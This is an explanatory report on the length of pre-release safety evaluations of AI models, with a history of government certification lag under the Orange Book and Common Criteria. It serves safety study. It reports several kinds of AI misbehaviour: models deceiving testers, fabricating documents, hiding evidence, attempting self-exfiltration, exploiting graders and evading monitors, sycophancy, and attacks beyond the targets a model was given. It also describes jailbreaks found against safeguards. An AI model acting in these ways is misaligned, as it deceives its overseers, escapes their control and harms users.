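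Expert red-teaming depends on people with rare skills, who may not be free when a model becomes available. Several can work on different weaknesses at the same time, as Microsoft's team of more than 70 did with GPT-5. For GPT-4o, OpenAI gave red-teamers successive unfinished versions from early March 2024, about two and a half months before release. This gave them more time, but they had to check whether a weakness in one version was still there in the next.

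### Work with a minimum length

The laboratory trial that CSIS cites is the clearest example of work that nobody can rush. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience five tasks that together model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use frontier models. They worked without instructors in 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025.

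Recruiting 306 people for four weeks would not have been equivalent, because each participant needed time to work out the methods and wait for biological processes. To pass the cell culture task, for example, a participant had to keep human cells alive through three rounds of growth and transfer to fresh dishes.

Even eight weeks was short. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the three core tasks, but 5 of 76 (6.6%) and 4 of 77 (5.2%) did. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The researchers suggest that future studies may need larger pilots or more time for participants.

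Developers released new models during the trial. Participants started with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, then received GPT-5 on 7 August and Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. The paper came out on 18 February 2026, nearly eight months after the first session and about two weeks after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. The result is still useful evidence of what novices can do with AI, but it came too late to inform the release of any model in the trial.

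For this reason the Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers might run such trials periodically instead of for each release, and apply the findings to comparable models. A release then doesn't have to wait for a trial, but developers have to assume that the next model will help novices about as much as the last. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their own results as a worst-case estimate, since the models and people's skill in using them keep improving.

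Some computer tests have a minimum length too. Bowley, in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, cites UK AISI's figures for one simulated attack on a corporate network. Claude Opus 4.6's best run used 100 million tokens, cost about $80 and took around 10 hours. A tester could easily afford to launch fifty runs at once, but none would finish much sooner, because each action depends on the result of the one before. At the same speed, a run of a billion tokens would take about four days, longer than Apollo had with Astra.

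Fixes have to happen in order as well. If each round of testing takes t days and each fix takes f days, an evaluation with n rounds of fixes lasts

(n + 1)t + nf

days. A three-day test followed by two rounds of two-day fixes therefore takes 13 days. Some developers are exploring ways to skip the repeat, by testing one checkpoint thoroughly and then using automated measurements to confirm that later versions have changed little. The Frontier Model Forum says these methods are not yet reliable.

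Writing up can involve a similar wait, because a tester may need the developer's approval before publishing. METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood that the staff were checking for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions.

### Why the work grows as models improve

Better models can do longer tasks, which need longer runs. UK AISI compared how long people need for each of 289 software and cyber tasks with the fewest tokens any AI agent had used to solve it. The longer a task takes a person, the more tokens an agent tends to need. A token budget that was large enough for last year's tasks will therefore cut a new model off before it can finish the tasks that matter now. The relationship is loose, and future models may solve the same tasks with fewer tokens, but testers will presumably keep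 choosing harder ones.

Benchmarks also become obsolete, because once a model solves nearly everything in a test, the test can no longer distinguish it from a stronger one. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), warned that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that the company's AI agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with additional training and help from human experts. By the last quarter of 2025, Armadin had concluded that those benchmarks were useless.

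METR's figures make it possible to estimate how long a test will last. Suppose a model has a time horizon of H hours, the test is reliable up to M hours, and time horizons double every D days. The test then has about

D × log₂(M/H)

days left. METR put Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 5.3 hours, and its suite is reliable up to about 16. The horizon therefore had to triple, which takes 1.6 doublings. METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days from models since 2023 and 89 days from models since 2024, so the suite should have lasted between 140 and 207 days. In fact METR posted a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on 8 May 2026, 165 days after Opus 4.5's release, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR had enlarged the suite only that January, and METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) was already describing it as nearly saturated.

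Testers can keep using a test that has become too easy by making it artificially harder. UK AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its short cyber tasks, because without the limit they succeed too often for the institute to calculate a time horizon. This keeps old and new models comparable, but the results understate what the new ones can do. Building harder tasks is a better solution, but if testers discover only after receiving a model that their tests are too easy, they have to design new ones during the access window.

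The third problem is that models increasingly recognise tests. A model that behaves well may be trustworthy, or it may have recognised the test. Apollo had this problem with Astra, which often wrote that it might be in a test. Testers can build more realistic scenarios or compare runs with and without such remarks. Both take time, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, concealed misbehavior and reasoned about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI reported that the model had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected this behavior, since more serious tendencies would then probably have come to light too. That holds only if serious deception is about as easy to detect as petty cheating, which is far from certain. METR might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less,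 because training could have taught it to avoid detection, and this concern is hard to dismiss. METR says that a traditional pre-deployment evaluation cannot establish whether a model has merely become better at evading monitors, and that testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, so a few more weeks with the model alone would not be enough.

### How far automation helps

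Software already runs most of the tests. Testers share tools such as Inspect, UK AISI's open-source framework, which METR adopted in place of its own. UK AISI has also released optstop, a program that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. These tools save computing time and spare each organisation from building its own, but testers need to check the effect of changing software. When METR compared its old system with Inspect on five models, two scored significantly higher on the old system.

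AI systems could save the most labor by reading transcripts. In a 2025 METR study, an automated monitor almost always detected when a model used hidden clues to answer questions it could not otherwise have answered, provided the model needed to reason in writing to use them. AI review also caught many cases of cheating by GPT-5. But OpenAI later found that Astra could underperform undetected when pushed to evade monitors, which is a reason not to leave this work entirely to machines. METR still has several people check each flagged run.

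AI systems could also build tests. One frontier developer dismissed Canal's concern about the price of zero-days by suggesting that its model use the open internet to find new ones. This is technically plausible, since Astra used two unknown flaws during OpenAI's V8 test. But it would mean sending an AI system to look for weaknesses in other people's software or systems. A test made only of flaws that a model has found will also tend to leave out those that models cannot find, which testers need to measure the limit of a model's ability.

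Judging the quality of difficult work is harder to automate. When METR ran an AI agent on a small set of real software tasks in 2025, its code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed manual review. Newer models can also exploit automatic graders. In 2026, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol had put exploits in its interim submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. A grader that checks only the final score would count such a run as a success, so people still have to decide what a surprising result means.

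Automation therefore shortens the repetitive steps, so the length of an evaluation comes to depend mainly on the other steps. Suppose a ten-day evaluation consists of one day of runs, four days of reading, and five days of learning how a new model behaves, deciding what the results mean and waiting for the developer to fix what the testers found. If AI makes the reading four times as fast, the evaluation takes seven days, and making the reading instantaneous would save only one more day. Testing whether novices can do the laboratory work still takes months.

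## What have short evaluations caught and missed?

Short evaluations have caught serious problems, some within hours. The best-documented miss, a ChatGPT update that flattered its users, had little to do with the length of testing. OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update although some of its testers had doubts. Time seems to matter more when testers don't yet know what they are looking for, or when they need to check that a developer's fix worked. This evidence all comes from individual cases. No study compares AI models by how long testers had them, so nobody can say what share of dangerous flaws a short evaluation misses.

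### An early version of Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Apollo, an outside tester, had examined an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and recommended that Anthropic not deploy it "either internally or externally". The snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any frontier model Apollo had studied before, and sometimes kept up the deception when testers questioned it. In some runs it fabricated legal documents or left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo did not think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

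Anthropic traced much of this behavior to the snapshot being too obedient to system prompts, the instructions that a business using the model can set at the start of a conversation. Most of Apollo's tests used system prompts that told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost". Anthropic then discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It did not think this was the only cause, and it changed the training in several ways. Early snapshots had almost always followed prompts to deceive the public, for instance by running a medical advice app that promoted sham products. The final model followed such prompts about as rarely as earlier Claude models did.

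This is good evidence for testing unfinished models, because Anthropic still had time to retrain this one. It is weaker evidence for using outside testers, since Anthropic had already seen largely the same problems itself. Apollo also never tested the final model, so Anthropic relied on its own tests of similar scenarios to conclude that the model now behaved roughly like others on the market. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum page *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* called it strange not to bring Apollo back, but judged companies that admit no risks at all far more harshly. Apollo already had the tests and later finished its work on Astra in three days, so repeating them would probably have taken only days.

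Another problem was that once Opus 4 believed it had begun copying itself out of Anthropic's servers, it would generally continue. Anthropic addressed this only near the end of training, and the behavior largely remained in the released model. The company saw no immediate threat, because models rarely start such attempts and it expected its security to stop them. Extra days with the finished model would have changed little, because Anthropic needed to act earlier in training.

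### Quick discoveries and unfinished repairs

Government testers have quickly found weaknesses in OpenAI's products, and OpenAI has often fixed them quickly. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI used early access to learn how the system was built, then attacked the released version. It found two flaws that could, in some circumstances, have given a sophisticated attacker control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

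CAISI at first concluded that attackers could not exploit these flaws. Further analysis showed that they could, and CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time. A team with only a few days to test and report might have stopped at the first conclusion.

UK AISI had longer, from May to August 2025, to attack OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It met OpenAI's staff about once a week and produced more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. After each round of attacks, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and UK AISI tried again. By the end, it took sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different forbidden requests. Developing one also set off so many automatic warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker. OpenAI concluded that continuing work of this kind can be more valuable than a single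 evaluation before release. That seems right, although time wasn't the only reason for the improvement. UK AISI also had unusually deep access, including prototypes of the safeguards and versions of the models with some protections removed.

In April 2026, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside red-teamers had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. But UK AISI did not have time to test that version properly. In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim argues that the public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards worked. He accepts that they may well have worked, but a few more days would have allowed UK AISI to find out.

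Three months later, GPT-5.6 got several rounds of testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round before launch, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one, but UK AISI expected further testing to turn up similar jailbreaks.

OpenAI's automated attacks on the same model show why it is difficult to know when to stop testing. The best universal jailbreak initially succeeded on 10% of tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, despite the safeguards. After further repairs it succeeded on none, but that result covers only an attack OpenAI already knew about. A better measure of progress is how much work testers need to find the next attack. Finding a jailbreak for biological misuse became much harder over three months in 2025, but finding one for GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards still took only hours. Real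 attackers would probably need longer than UK AISI, which could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policies. Even so, another round of testing would probably have found another jailbreak, and the record doesn't show how many rounds would have been enough.

More time helped OpenAI establish what Astra could do. OpenAI could not at first rule out that Astra had Critical cyber ability, and 25 days later it concluded that Astra did. Astra's perfect benchmark score was not enough to settle this, so OpenAI also had experts test the model on a well-defended browser and operating system, where it found previously unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks. Part of the 25 days went into strengthening safeguards, so the assessment itself may have needed less time.

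### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o, then one of its main models, and it finished the rollout the next day. The update was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

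OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed a new version of GPT-4o before launch. Automated evaluations generally looked good, as did an A/B test comparing the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. But some of the experts who spent time talking to the model reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off, and others were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, yet it had not asked these experts to look for it and had no test for it in its release process. Managers gave the favorable test results more weight than the experts' impressions because users seemed to like the model.

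The A/B test relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a reward based on the same kind of ratings to the model's training. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the new reward helped weaken the main one, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI was therefore judging the model partly by the kind of approval it had trained the model to win, and a longer test or more users would not have fixed that.

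OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy directly, since a suitable test existed, but it had not made one a condition of release. A month later, Anthropic's published assessment of Opus 4 included such tests, some with simulated users who were manic or delusional. For part of this work, Anthropic reused a method from research it had published in 2023.

The best argument that more time would have helped is that, with another week, the experts might have worked out why the model felt wrong and produced examples that were harder to dismiss. But OpenAI would have had to treat their unease as a reason to investigate, which it did not do at the time. It has since committed to letting behavior problems block a launch, even when the evidence is a matter of judgement and the user statistics look good. It also planned an optional early phase in which volunteers would give direct feedback. That might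 have caught the problem, since two days of wide use were enough to reveal it.

OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. By its own account, OpenAI uses outside red-teaming only for frontier models and risky new kinds of product, so longer access windows for METR or UK AISI would probably have made no difference to an update like this.

### Two months with GPT-4

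According to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*, testers had up to six months with GPT-4 and did not discover dangerous capabilities until two months in. This is the most direct evidence that some dangers take a long time to find, but it is also the weakest. It comes from one unnamed person, who did not identify the capabilities and who is hardly neutral, having accused OpenAI of not prioritising public safety.

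The unnamed source's claim is at least plausible. The Financial Times (2023) reported that Andrew White, an outside expert testing GPT-4, found that the model could give alarming help with chemical weapons once it had access to outside sources of information. OpenAI dealt with this before releasing the model more widely. White made the discovery during the six months of testing, but the newspaper did not say when, so it may or may not be what the source had in mind.

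If the report is accurate, an access window of a few weeks would have been too short for GPT-4. Testers may not need two months with each model today, because they can now check for the same chemical knowledge on the first day with a prepared set of questions. A short window limits testers more when a model has an ability that nobody has thought to test for. Most access windows since 2024 have left little time for open-ended exploration that might find such abilities.

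Windows Central also reports a complaint that in 2024 OpenAI sent invitations to GPT-4o's launch party before the safety team had run its tests. If so, OpenAI did not expect the test results to change the launch date. The sycophantic update came almost a year after that launch, so this rush does not explain it.

### Problems that surfaced after release in 2026

The most serious such case from 2026 is GPT-5.6 Sol's readiness to attack targets it had not been told to attack. OpenAI tested for this, and found the 56% rate, only after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI ran the test without its production safeguards, so the rate does not describe what customers experienced, but it does show that the model had this tendency. The model had been generally available for about eight weeks when OpenAI published the result.

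There had been a hint. At launch, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended in coding tasks, though it seldom did so. A low average can conceal a high rate in a rare situation. Suppose that one task in 10,000 is so hard, and offers such a tempting shortcut, that the model misbehaves 56% of the time, and that it behaves perfectly in all the others. Its overall rate of misbehavior is then 0.0056%. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each run, the chance that testers see it happen at least once in n independent runs is

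1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Testers would need to run about 53,000 ordinary tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing the misbehavior, but only four hard ones. They can therefore finish in an afternoon if they know which situation to create, but may otherwise run tests for weeks and find nothing. Disclosures about models' behavior in cyber tests also made Anthropic less certain of its own risk assessment in August 2026.

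Developers can now imitate some of the conditions of real use. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past conversations between users and GPT-5.5, had Sol write a new final answer to each, and used software to label the answers that broke its rules. It forecast, for example, that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of Sol's turns would break its policy on harassment. To check the method, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5, and the simulated rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.2. The method finds rare problems quickly, but it relies on what people asked the previous model and finds only the kinds of bad answer that the software is set up to label. If OpenAI had replayed conversations with the flattering GPT-4o and not labeled the answers for sycophancy, it would probably have missed the problem again.

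Other failures in 2026 arose in the products built around models. According to SecurityWeek, the security company Zenity reported a serious flaw in one of OpenAI's agent products in June, and OpenAI fixed it within days. In April Anthropic said that its coding tool, Claude Code, had recently got worse because of software bugs, which had by then been fixed. Transformer also mentions investigations into Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, for generating sexual images of people without their consent. Testers could have checked for this in minutes. It is unclear whether xAI didn't check or knew of the problem and released the feature anyway.

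### Why the misses happened

| Problem | When it came to light | Main cause | Would more time have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's dangerous abilities | Reportedly after two months of testing, before release | Testers had to explore without prepared tests | Yes, if the report is accurate |
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | Two days after the rollout finished | No test for it, and OpenAI overruled its experts' doubts | Only if OpenAI had used it to pursue those doubts |
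| Flaws in ChatGPT Agent | After release | Testers at first thought the flaws harmless | Probably |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's attacks on infrastructure | After release | No test recreated the situation | Not with the existing tests |
| Flaw in an OpenAI agent product, 2026 | After release | Unclear | Possibly |
| Faults in Claude Code | In use | Bugs in the software | Not by testing the model alone |
| Sexual images from Grok | After release | Missing test or disregarded risk | Probably not |

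The table includes GPT-4, even though its testers found the danger in time, because a shorter evaluation would presumably have missed it. The table cannot show how often each cause occurs, because it contains only cases that someone discovered and made public. Developers also choose which of their testers' successes to publish. There is nothing yet to classify for safeguards like GPT-5.5's, where the repair may have worked.

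Researchers have compared drugs by how quickly regulators reviewed them. A similar study of AI models would have to account for developers holding back the models that worry them most. Astra got several extra weeks because early results alarmed OpenAI. A simple comparison might therefore link longer testing to more dangerous models, even if every extra day had made those models safer.

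## Why were government-evaluated computers out of date when certified?

Evaluators could test a computer system only once its maker had built it, and makers usually began selling it before the tests were over. Makers also released newer versions during testing, so the certified version was often not the one on sale. The US government met this problem under the Orange Book in the 1980s and again under the international scheme that replaced it. Here, "certification lag" means the time between a product's completion and the end of its evaluation. The schemes had other problems too. Few customers wanted the strongest protections the Orange Book promoted, and certified products turned out to be no harder to attack than others.

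### What the Orange Book required

In 1970 the US Air Force wanted to keep classified information on computers that people without security clearance could also use. Time-sharing had recently let many people use one machine at once, but a panel of experts had just concluded that existing technology could not safely keep such users apart. Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* follows the government's search for an answer over the next four decades. Lipner reviewed the Orange Book before its publication and later led Microsoft's program for secure software development, and so knew the scheme well and also saw it from the vendors' side.

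During the 1970s the government mostly paid contractors to build secure systems. Late in the decade the Defense Department changed its approach so that ordinary computer companies would build the products and the government would evaluate them. In 1981 the department set up what became the National Computer Security Center (NCSC) inside the National Security Agency. In August 1983 the center published its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, which most people called the Orange Book after the color of its cover.

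The Orange Book mainly distinguishes between two ways of controlling access to data. Under discretionary control, the owner of a file decides who may read it. Under mandatory control, the system compares labels on the data with each user's clearance, and the owner cannot override the result. The system must also prevent a program from copying Top Secret data into a file that someone with only a Secret clearance can open. Classes C1 and C2 require only discretionary control, while B1 and above require both.

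| Class | Main requirement | Likely candidate, as officials saw it in 1982 | Evaluations completed, 1984–98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can protect their data from one another | Unix | 1 |
| C2 | Individual logins and a record of security-relevant actions | IBM's MVS with a security add-on | 32 |
| B1 | Labels on data and mandatory control | A modified version of Honeywell's GCOS 3 | 28 |
| B2 | A formal security policy and attention to hidden channels that could leak data | Multics, as adapted for the Pentagon | 6 |
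| B3 | A tamperproof security core small enough to analyse fully | A redesigned Multics that nobody finished | 5 |
| A1 | The functions of B3, with mathematical verification of the design | Honeywell's SCOMP, among others | 4 |

The counts come from Lipner and include some databases and network components. Several products appear more than once because their makers had successive versions evaluated. Products that didn't meet the requirements for any higher class got a D.

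The NCSC expected vendors to get C2 ratings for their existing products quickly and then work toward higher ones. Its staff called B1 "training wheels" for mandatory control and thought the interesting work would be at B2 and above. But the NCSC had completed only 20 evaluations in seven years by the end of 1990, and Multics and SCOMP were the only general-purpose operating systems rated B2 or higher.

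Certification in the highest class, A1, was slow partly because vendors had to verify the system's design mathematically. This took a very large effort for SCOMP, because the software tools were slow and left much tedious analysis to be done by hand. A1 did not require proof of the source code. In one verification project of the period, highly trained specialists proved the correctness of two to six lines of code per working day. At that rate, a program of 4,000 lines takes between 670 and 2,000 days of a specialist's work. The NCSC had considered a class A2 that required proof down to the source code, but it reduced this to a speculative passage about what might come after A1.

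### On sale before certification

Most products did not need mathematical proof, but they still reached the market before the NCSC's list. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991), a study of American computer security, drew on a briefing from NCSC officials to describe the process in five phases:

1. In the *pre-review phase*, the vendor proposed a target class and a technical approach, and the NCSC worked out how many staff it would need.
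2. In the *vendor assistance phase*, NCSC staff followed the product's development and commented on it. This could start at any stage and usually ended six to eight months before release.
3. In the *design analysis phase*, evaluators used analytic tools to examine the design and implementation in depth, and wrote an initial report. The vendor usually released the product to beta testers at this point.
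4. In the *formal evaluation phase*, evaluators tested the finished product and tried to break into it. If it passed, it joined the Evaluated Products List. Vendors usually began shipping to ordinary customers during this phase.
5. In the *ratings maintenance phase*, the vendor could keep its rating as it brought out new versions.

Lipner gives the years in which evaluations ended but not their duration, though these phases imply a minimum. If design analysis began when vendor assistance ended, it started six to eight months before release. Formal evaluation finished some time after release, so the two phases together took more than six to eight months, even if nothing went wrong. The customer saw only the time after release as lag, because the earlier work ran alongside development.

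The NCSC was therefore involved before the product was finished, but its staff tried not to advise vendors during the assistance phase, partly for legal reasons. A vendor could receive comments for months and still discover later that it had misunderstood a requirement.

Evaluators needed to examine the working product as well as the design. A design review can catch some mistakes early. The National Research Council describes early systems that attached passwords to files instead of to users. These appeared to control access, but nobody could tell which user had done what. A design review would probably have caught this mistake before it became too expensive to fix. But evaluators need the working product to check that programmers have followed the design correctly, and the National Research Council found the NCSC's examination of working products very time-consuming.

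In May 1982, a public draft of the criteria named RACF, a security add-on that IBM already sold, as a candidate for class C2. When the NCSC finished evaluating RACF in 1984, it rated the product C1, one class lower. According to discussions at the time, RACF did not guarantee that a new file would be free of data left over from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought this protection would slow the system too much, but a competing product, ACF2, provided it and was rated C2 at about the same time. To reach C2, IBM would have had to change a product that customers were already using.

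### Disputes and documents

Lipner says RACF's problem should have been evident from the Orange Book's text, but many later disputes were about what the text meant. The people who wrote it had worked together for years and shared a vocabulary. The NCSC then gave the evaluations to teams who had not necessarily been part of their discussions. It had also removed the draft's examples of real products, so the teams had to decide what each class meant without them.

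For a C2 rating, a system had to control access to "named objects", such as files and programs. It was unclear whether a channel through which two running programs exchange messages was also a named object. If it was, the vendor had to add access controls and keep records of its use. Vendors and evaluators also argued about how far logins and record-keeping should apply to operators in the machine room, who had physical access to the computer, its printouts and its storage, and could remove a tape.

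In 1985 the NCSC opened an online forum for such questions, and by 2000 the forum had more than 2,500 entries. An entry from March 1988 defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security." Vendors could not plan for this requirement because it could grow with every meeting. The NCSC eventually made its interpretation process more formal, but vendors still found it opaque and one-sided.

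Products with unusual designs probably had the most trouble in evaluation. A former employee of one vendor told Lipner about a distributed system that controlled access in an unfamiliar way. The evaluators made the company build an extra tool to report access rights in a form they understood. They also demanded an isolated security core on a computer used only for administration, even though the computer ran no untrusted programs and had no untrusted users. The employee thought evaluators invented an interpretation whenever a product did not work as they expected. The evaluators might have replied that they needed to understand a product before they could certify it.

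The same difficulty explains the growing demand for documents. For C2 and B1, the Orange Book required little more than two manuals, test documents, and general descriptions of how the system protected data and of the interfaces between its modules. B1 added an informal model of the security policy. By the mid-1980s evaluators wanted much more detailed design documents, even at these modest levels, because they said they could not otherwise understand the product well enough. Commercial vendors' documents were often incomplete or described an earlier version. The vendors hired staff and contractors to write new ones for the evaluators, but the product's own developers did not use them.

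Vendors kept developing their systems while all of this went on. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, said that by the time evaluators finished with a system, its vendor had moved on by three or four versions. That figure was his impression rather than a count, and he gave it while arguing against attempts to prove every part of a system correct. But faster proofs would not have solved the problem, since most evaluations involved no proofs.

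### Keeping a rating through new versions

Under ratings maintenance, the NCSC let a vendor improve a C2 or B1 product and keep its rating without a complete new evaluation. In principle, this removed most of the lag after the first certificate, because evaluators reviewed the changes instead of starting again. It did not cover products rated B2 and above, where evaluations were most demanding and vendors had the most to gain from avoiding another one.

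A rating also did not cover uses that the evaluation had left out. In 1991 none of the computers the NCSC had rated included network software in the evaluated version, although many customers would connect them to networks. Installing the software formally voided the rating and added security-critical code that no evaluator had examined. Customers could therefore lose the certificate's protection on the first day, even if they bought the exact version on the list. The always-on agents that OpenAI later ran on Astra raised a milder form of the same problem.

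The National Research Council proposed a different division of the work, in which an independent team would review the design before release, when a fundamental mistake was still easy to correct. The vendor would then do its normal quality checks, perhaps with a minimal outside evaluation of the implementation, and start selling the product. Most of the evaluation of the working product would happen in the field, through audits of installed systems and an organised system for reporting and tracking security incidents. If a new version changed the product's functions, the team would review the design of those changes. A version that only fixed bugs would need no special approval, because the field evaluation would cover it.

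This would have got products to customers sooner and let evaluators learn from faults that appeared in real use, but the first customers would have had less assurance. The National Research Council accepted this and expected buyers who cared most about security to wait. That trade-off is reasonable when the buyer bears most of the risk, and the proposal concerned the level of security that commercial customers generally needed. The Council did not suggest relaxing the rules for the most sensitive military systems, and even raised the possibility of reviving A2 for them. The trade-off is less fair when a flaw can hurt people who never chose to buy the product, since they cannot protect themselves by waiting.

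The proposal also relied on vendors to respond to reports. It assumed that customers would start to demand products that met a new set of general security principles, and that vendors would then welcome field evaluation because it helped their sales or reduced their legal liability. The National Research Council had little evidence for this, and worried that few people outside the Defense Department saw the point of independent evaluation.

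### The queue under the Common Criteria

The Orange Book scheme was open only to American vendors, so other countries set up their own. A company selling a product on both sides of the Atlantic then had to have it evaluated twice. In the late 1990s governments agreed to use a shared standard, the Common Criteria, and to recognise one another's certificates. Twenty-two countries had joined by 2006, and a single evaluation at any of the four lowest assurance levels was valid in all of them.

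In the United States, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), formed by the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, ran the scheme. A vendor wrote a "security target" describing what its product was supposed to do, and chose and paid one of ten accredited commercial laboratories to check the product against it. Government validators reviewed the laboratory's work as it went along and issued the certificate. A certified product therefore met its stated claims but could still be insecure.

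From July 2002, federal policy required agencies to buy evaluated products for national security systems, which hold classified information or support intelligence and military work. Policymakers evidently expected certification to lag behind new technology, because they allowed exceptions, including when evaluated products did not contain the most current technology.

*Information Assurance* (2006), an investigation for Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), shows how common the problem was. Of the 18 agencies that had bought NIAP-evaluated products, ten said that the products on the list were not the latest versions. These ten included every agency that reported trouble buying evaluated products. Seven agencies said that products they needed were not on the list. GAO did not verify these answers, and they do not show how old the listed versions were.

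GAO's figures also allow a rough estimate of how long evaluations took. In February 2006 there were 142 products in evaluation, and five to seven new ones entered each month. By Little's law, the average stay is the number present divided by the rate of arrival:

142 / 7 ≈ 20 months, and 142 / 5 ≈ 28 months.

This simple calculation assumes that products left evaluation about as fast as they entered it, but they left more slowly. The number in evaluation grew from about 20 in fiscal year 2002 to about seven times that by 2006.

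The totals for the whole period offer a check. Between January 2002 and February 2006, the list of evaluated products grew from about 20 to 127, so about 107 evaluations finished in 49 months. If the number of products in evaluation grew steadily from 20 to 142, it averaged 81, for a total of 81 × 49 ≈ 4,000 months of evaluation. Dividing that among the 107 products that finished and the 142 that had not gives 16 months each. The true average must have been longer, because more than half of these products had not finished evaluation.

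Evaluation may even have taken longer than 28 months. On the same assumptions, 229 products entered during the 49 months, or 4.7 a month, and at that rate 142 products take about 30 months to accumulate. But some vendors may have given up or let an evaluation stall, which would make these figures too high for everyone else. About two years seems a fair estimate.

Vendors would have reported a longer time, because they counted from the day they decided to seek a certificate, while laboratories counted from the day they signed a contract to the day they finished testing. Laboratory officials said vendors needed about six months on average to prepare their documents before testing could begin. If the vendors of the 142 products had already done that work when the count began, their full wait was about 26 to 34 months. A vendor that released a new version every 18 months, and applied only when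 each version was ready, would never have had a certificate for its current product.

GAO describes several ways to avoid certifying a product that is already out of date. One vendor it visited started the evaluation before releasing its product. Others could use NIAP's maintenance program, which resembled the earlier ratings maintenance and let evaluators check only what had changed in a new version. Companies got through later evaluations faster if they kept their documents up to date or fixed flaws promptly. So vendors controlled part of the delay, and many seem to have underestimated the work involved.

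NIAP was also short of validators, which limited how much more laboratories could have helped. It lost about four government validators and six contractors in fiscal year 2005. Many of the others were close to retirement, and the job did not attract recent graduates. A new validator took 12 to 24 months to become proficient, about as long as an evaluation took. NIAP hoped to get permission to charge for validations and use the fees to hire more people, but even if Congress had agreed at once, the new staff would not have been proficient until 2007 or 2008.

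### Narrower tests

By 2005 some Common Criteria countries had begun to question whether the process worked. Lipner reports that the members concluded that detailed examinations based on extensive design documents had brought no benefit. They moved to evaluations that narrowly specify a product's security features and the tests for each one. In early 2014 the American scheme announced that broad evaluation of operating systems, the central activity of the Orange Book, did not improve security enough to justify its cost. From then on it would test only specific features.

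NIAP combined the narrower tests with time limits. By 2025 it gave a laboratory about six months to complete an evaluation, and it removed a product from its current list after two years unless the vendor kept the certificate up to date. If products had still arrived at five to seven a month, a six-month limit would have kept the number in evaluation between 30 and 42, instead of 142. The two-year rule stops obsolete products from staying on the list indefinitely, though it doesn't make evaluations faster.

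Evaluators can keep to a schedule like this because much of the argument happens before the evaluation starts. If a test specifies which messages a firewall must block, the vendor can run it before applying, and the evaluator does not have to decide what "security relevant" means. Different laboratories are also more likely to reach the same result. These are large improvements on the process that vendors complained about in the 1980s.

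But evaluators gave up the chance to find problems that nobody had thought to specify. A product can pass a test that its login screen rejects wrong passwords and still have a flaw that lets an attacker bypass the screen. A skilled evaluator with the design documents and time to explore might notice that flaw, although experience under the old system suggests that evaluators did not find such flaws often enough. The reform also dropped much of the design examination, the part that the National Research Council had most wanted to keep in 1991. The two judgements conflict less than they seem to, because the Council wanted experts to review a design while the vendor could still change it, whereas Common Criteria evaluators had often been reading documents that a vendor had written for the evaluation.

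### Was the delay to blame?

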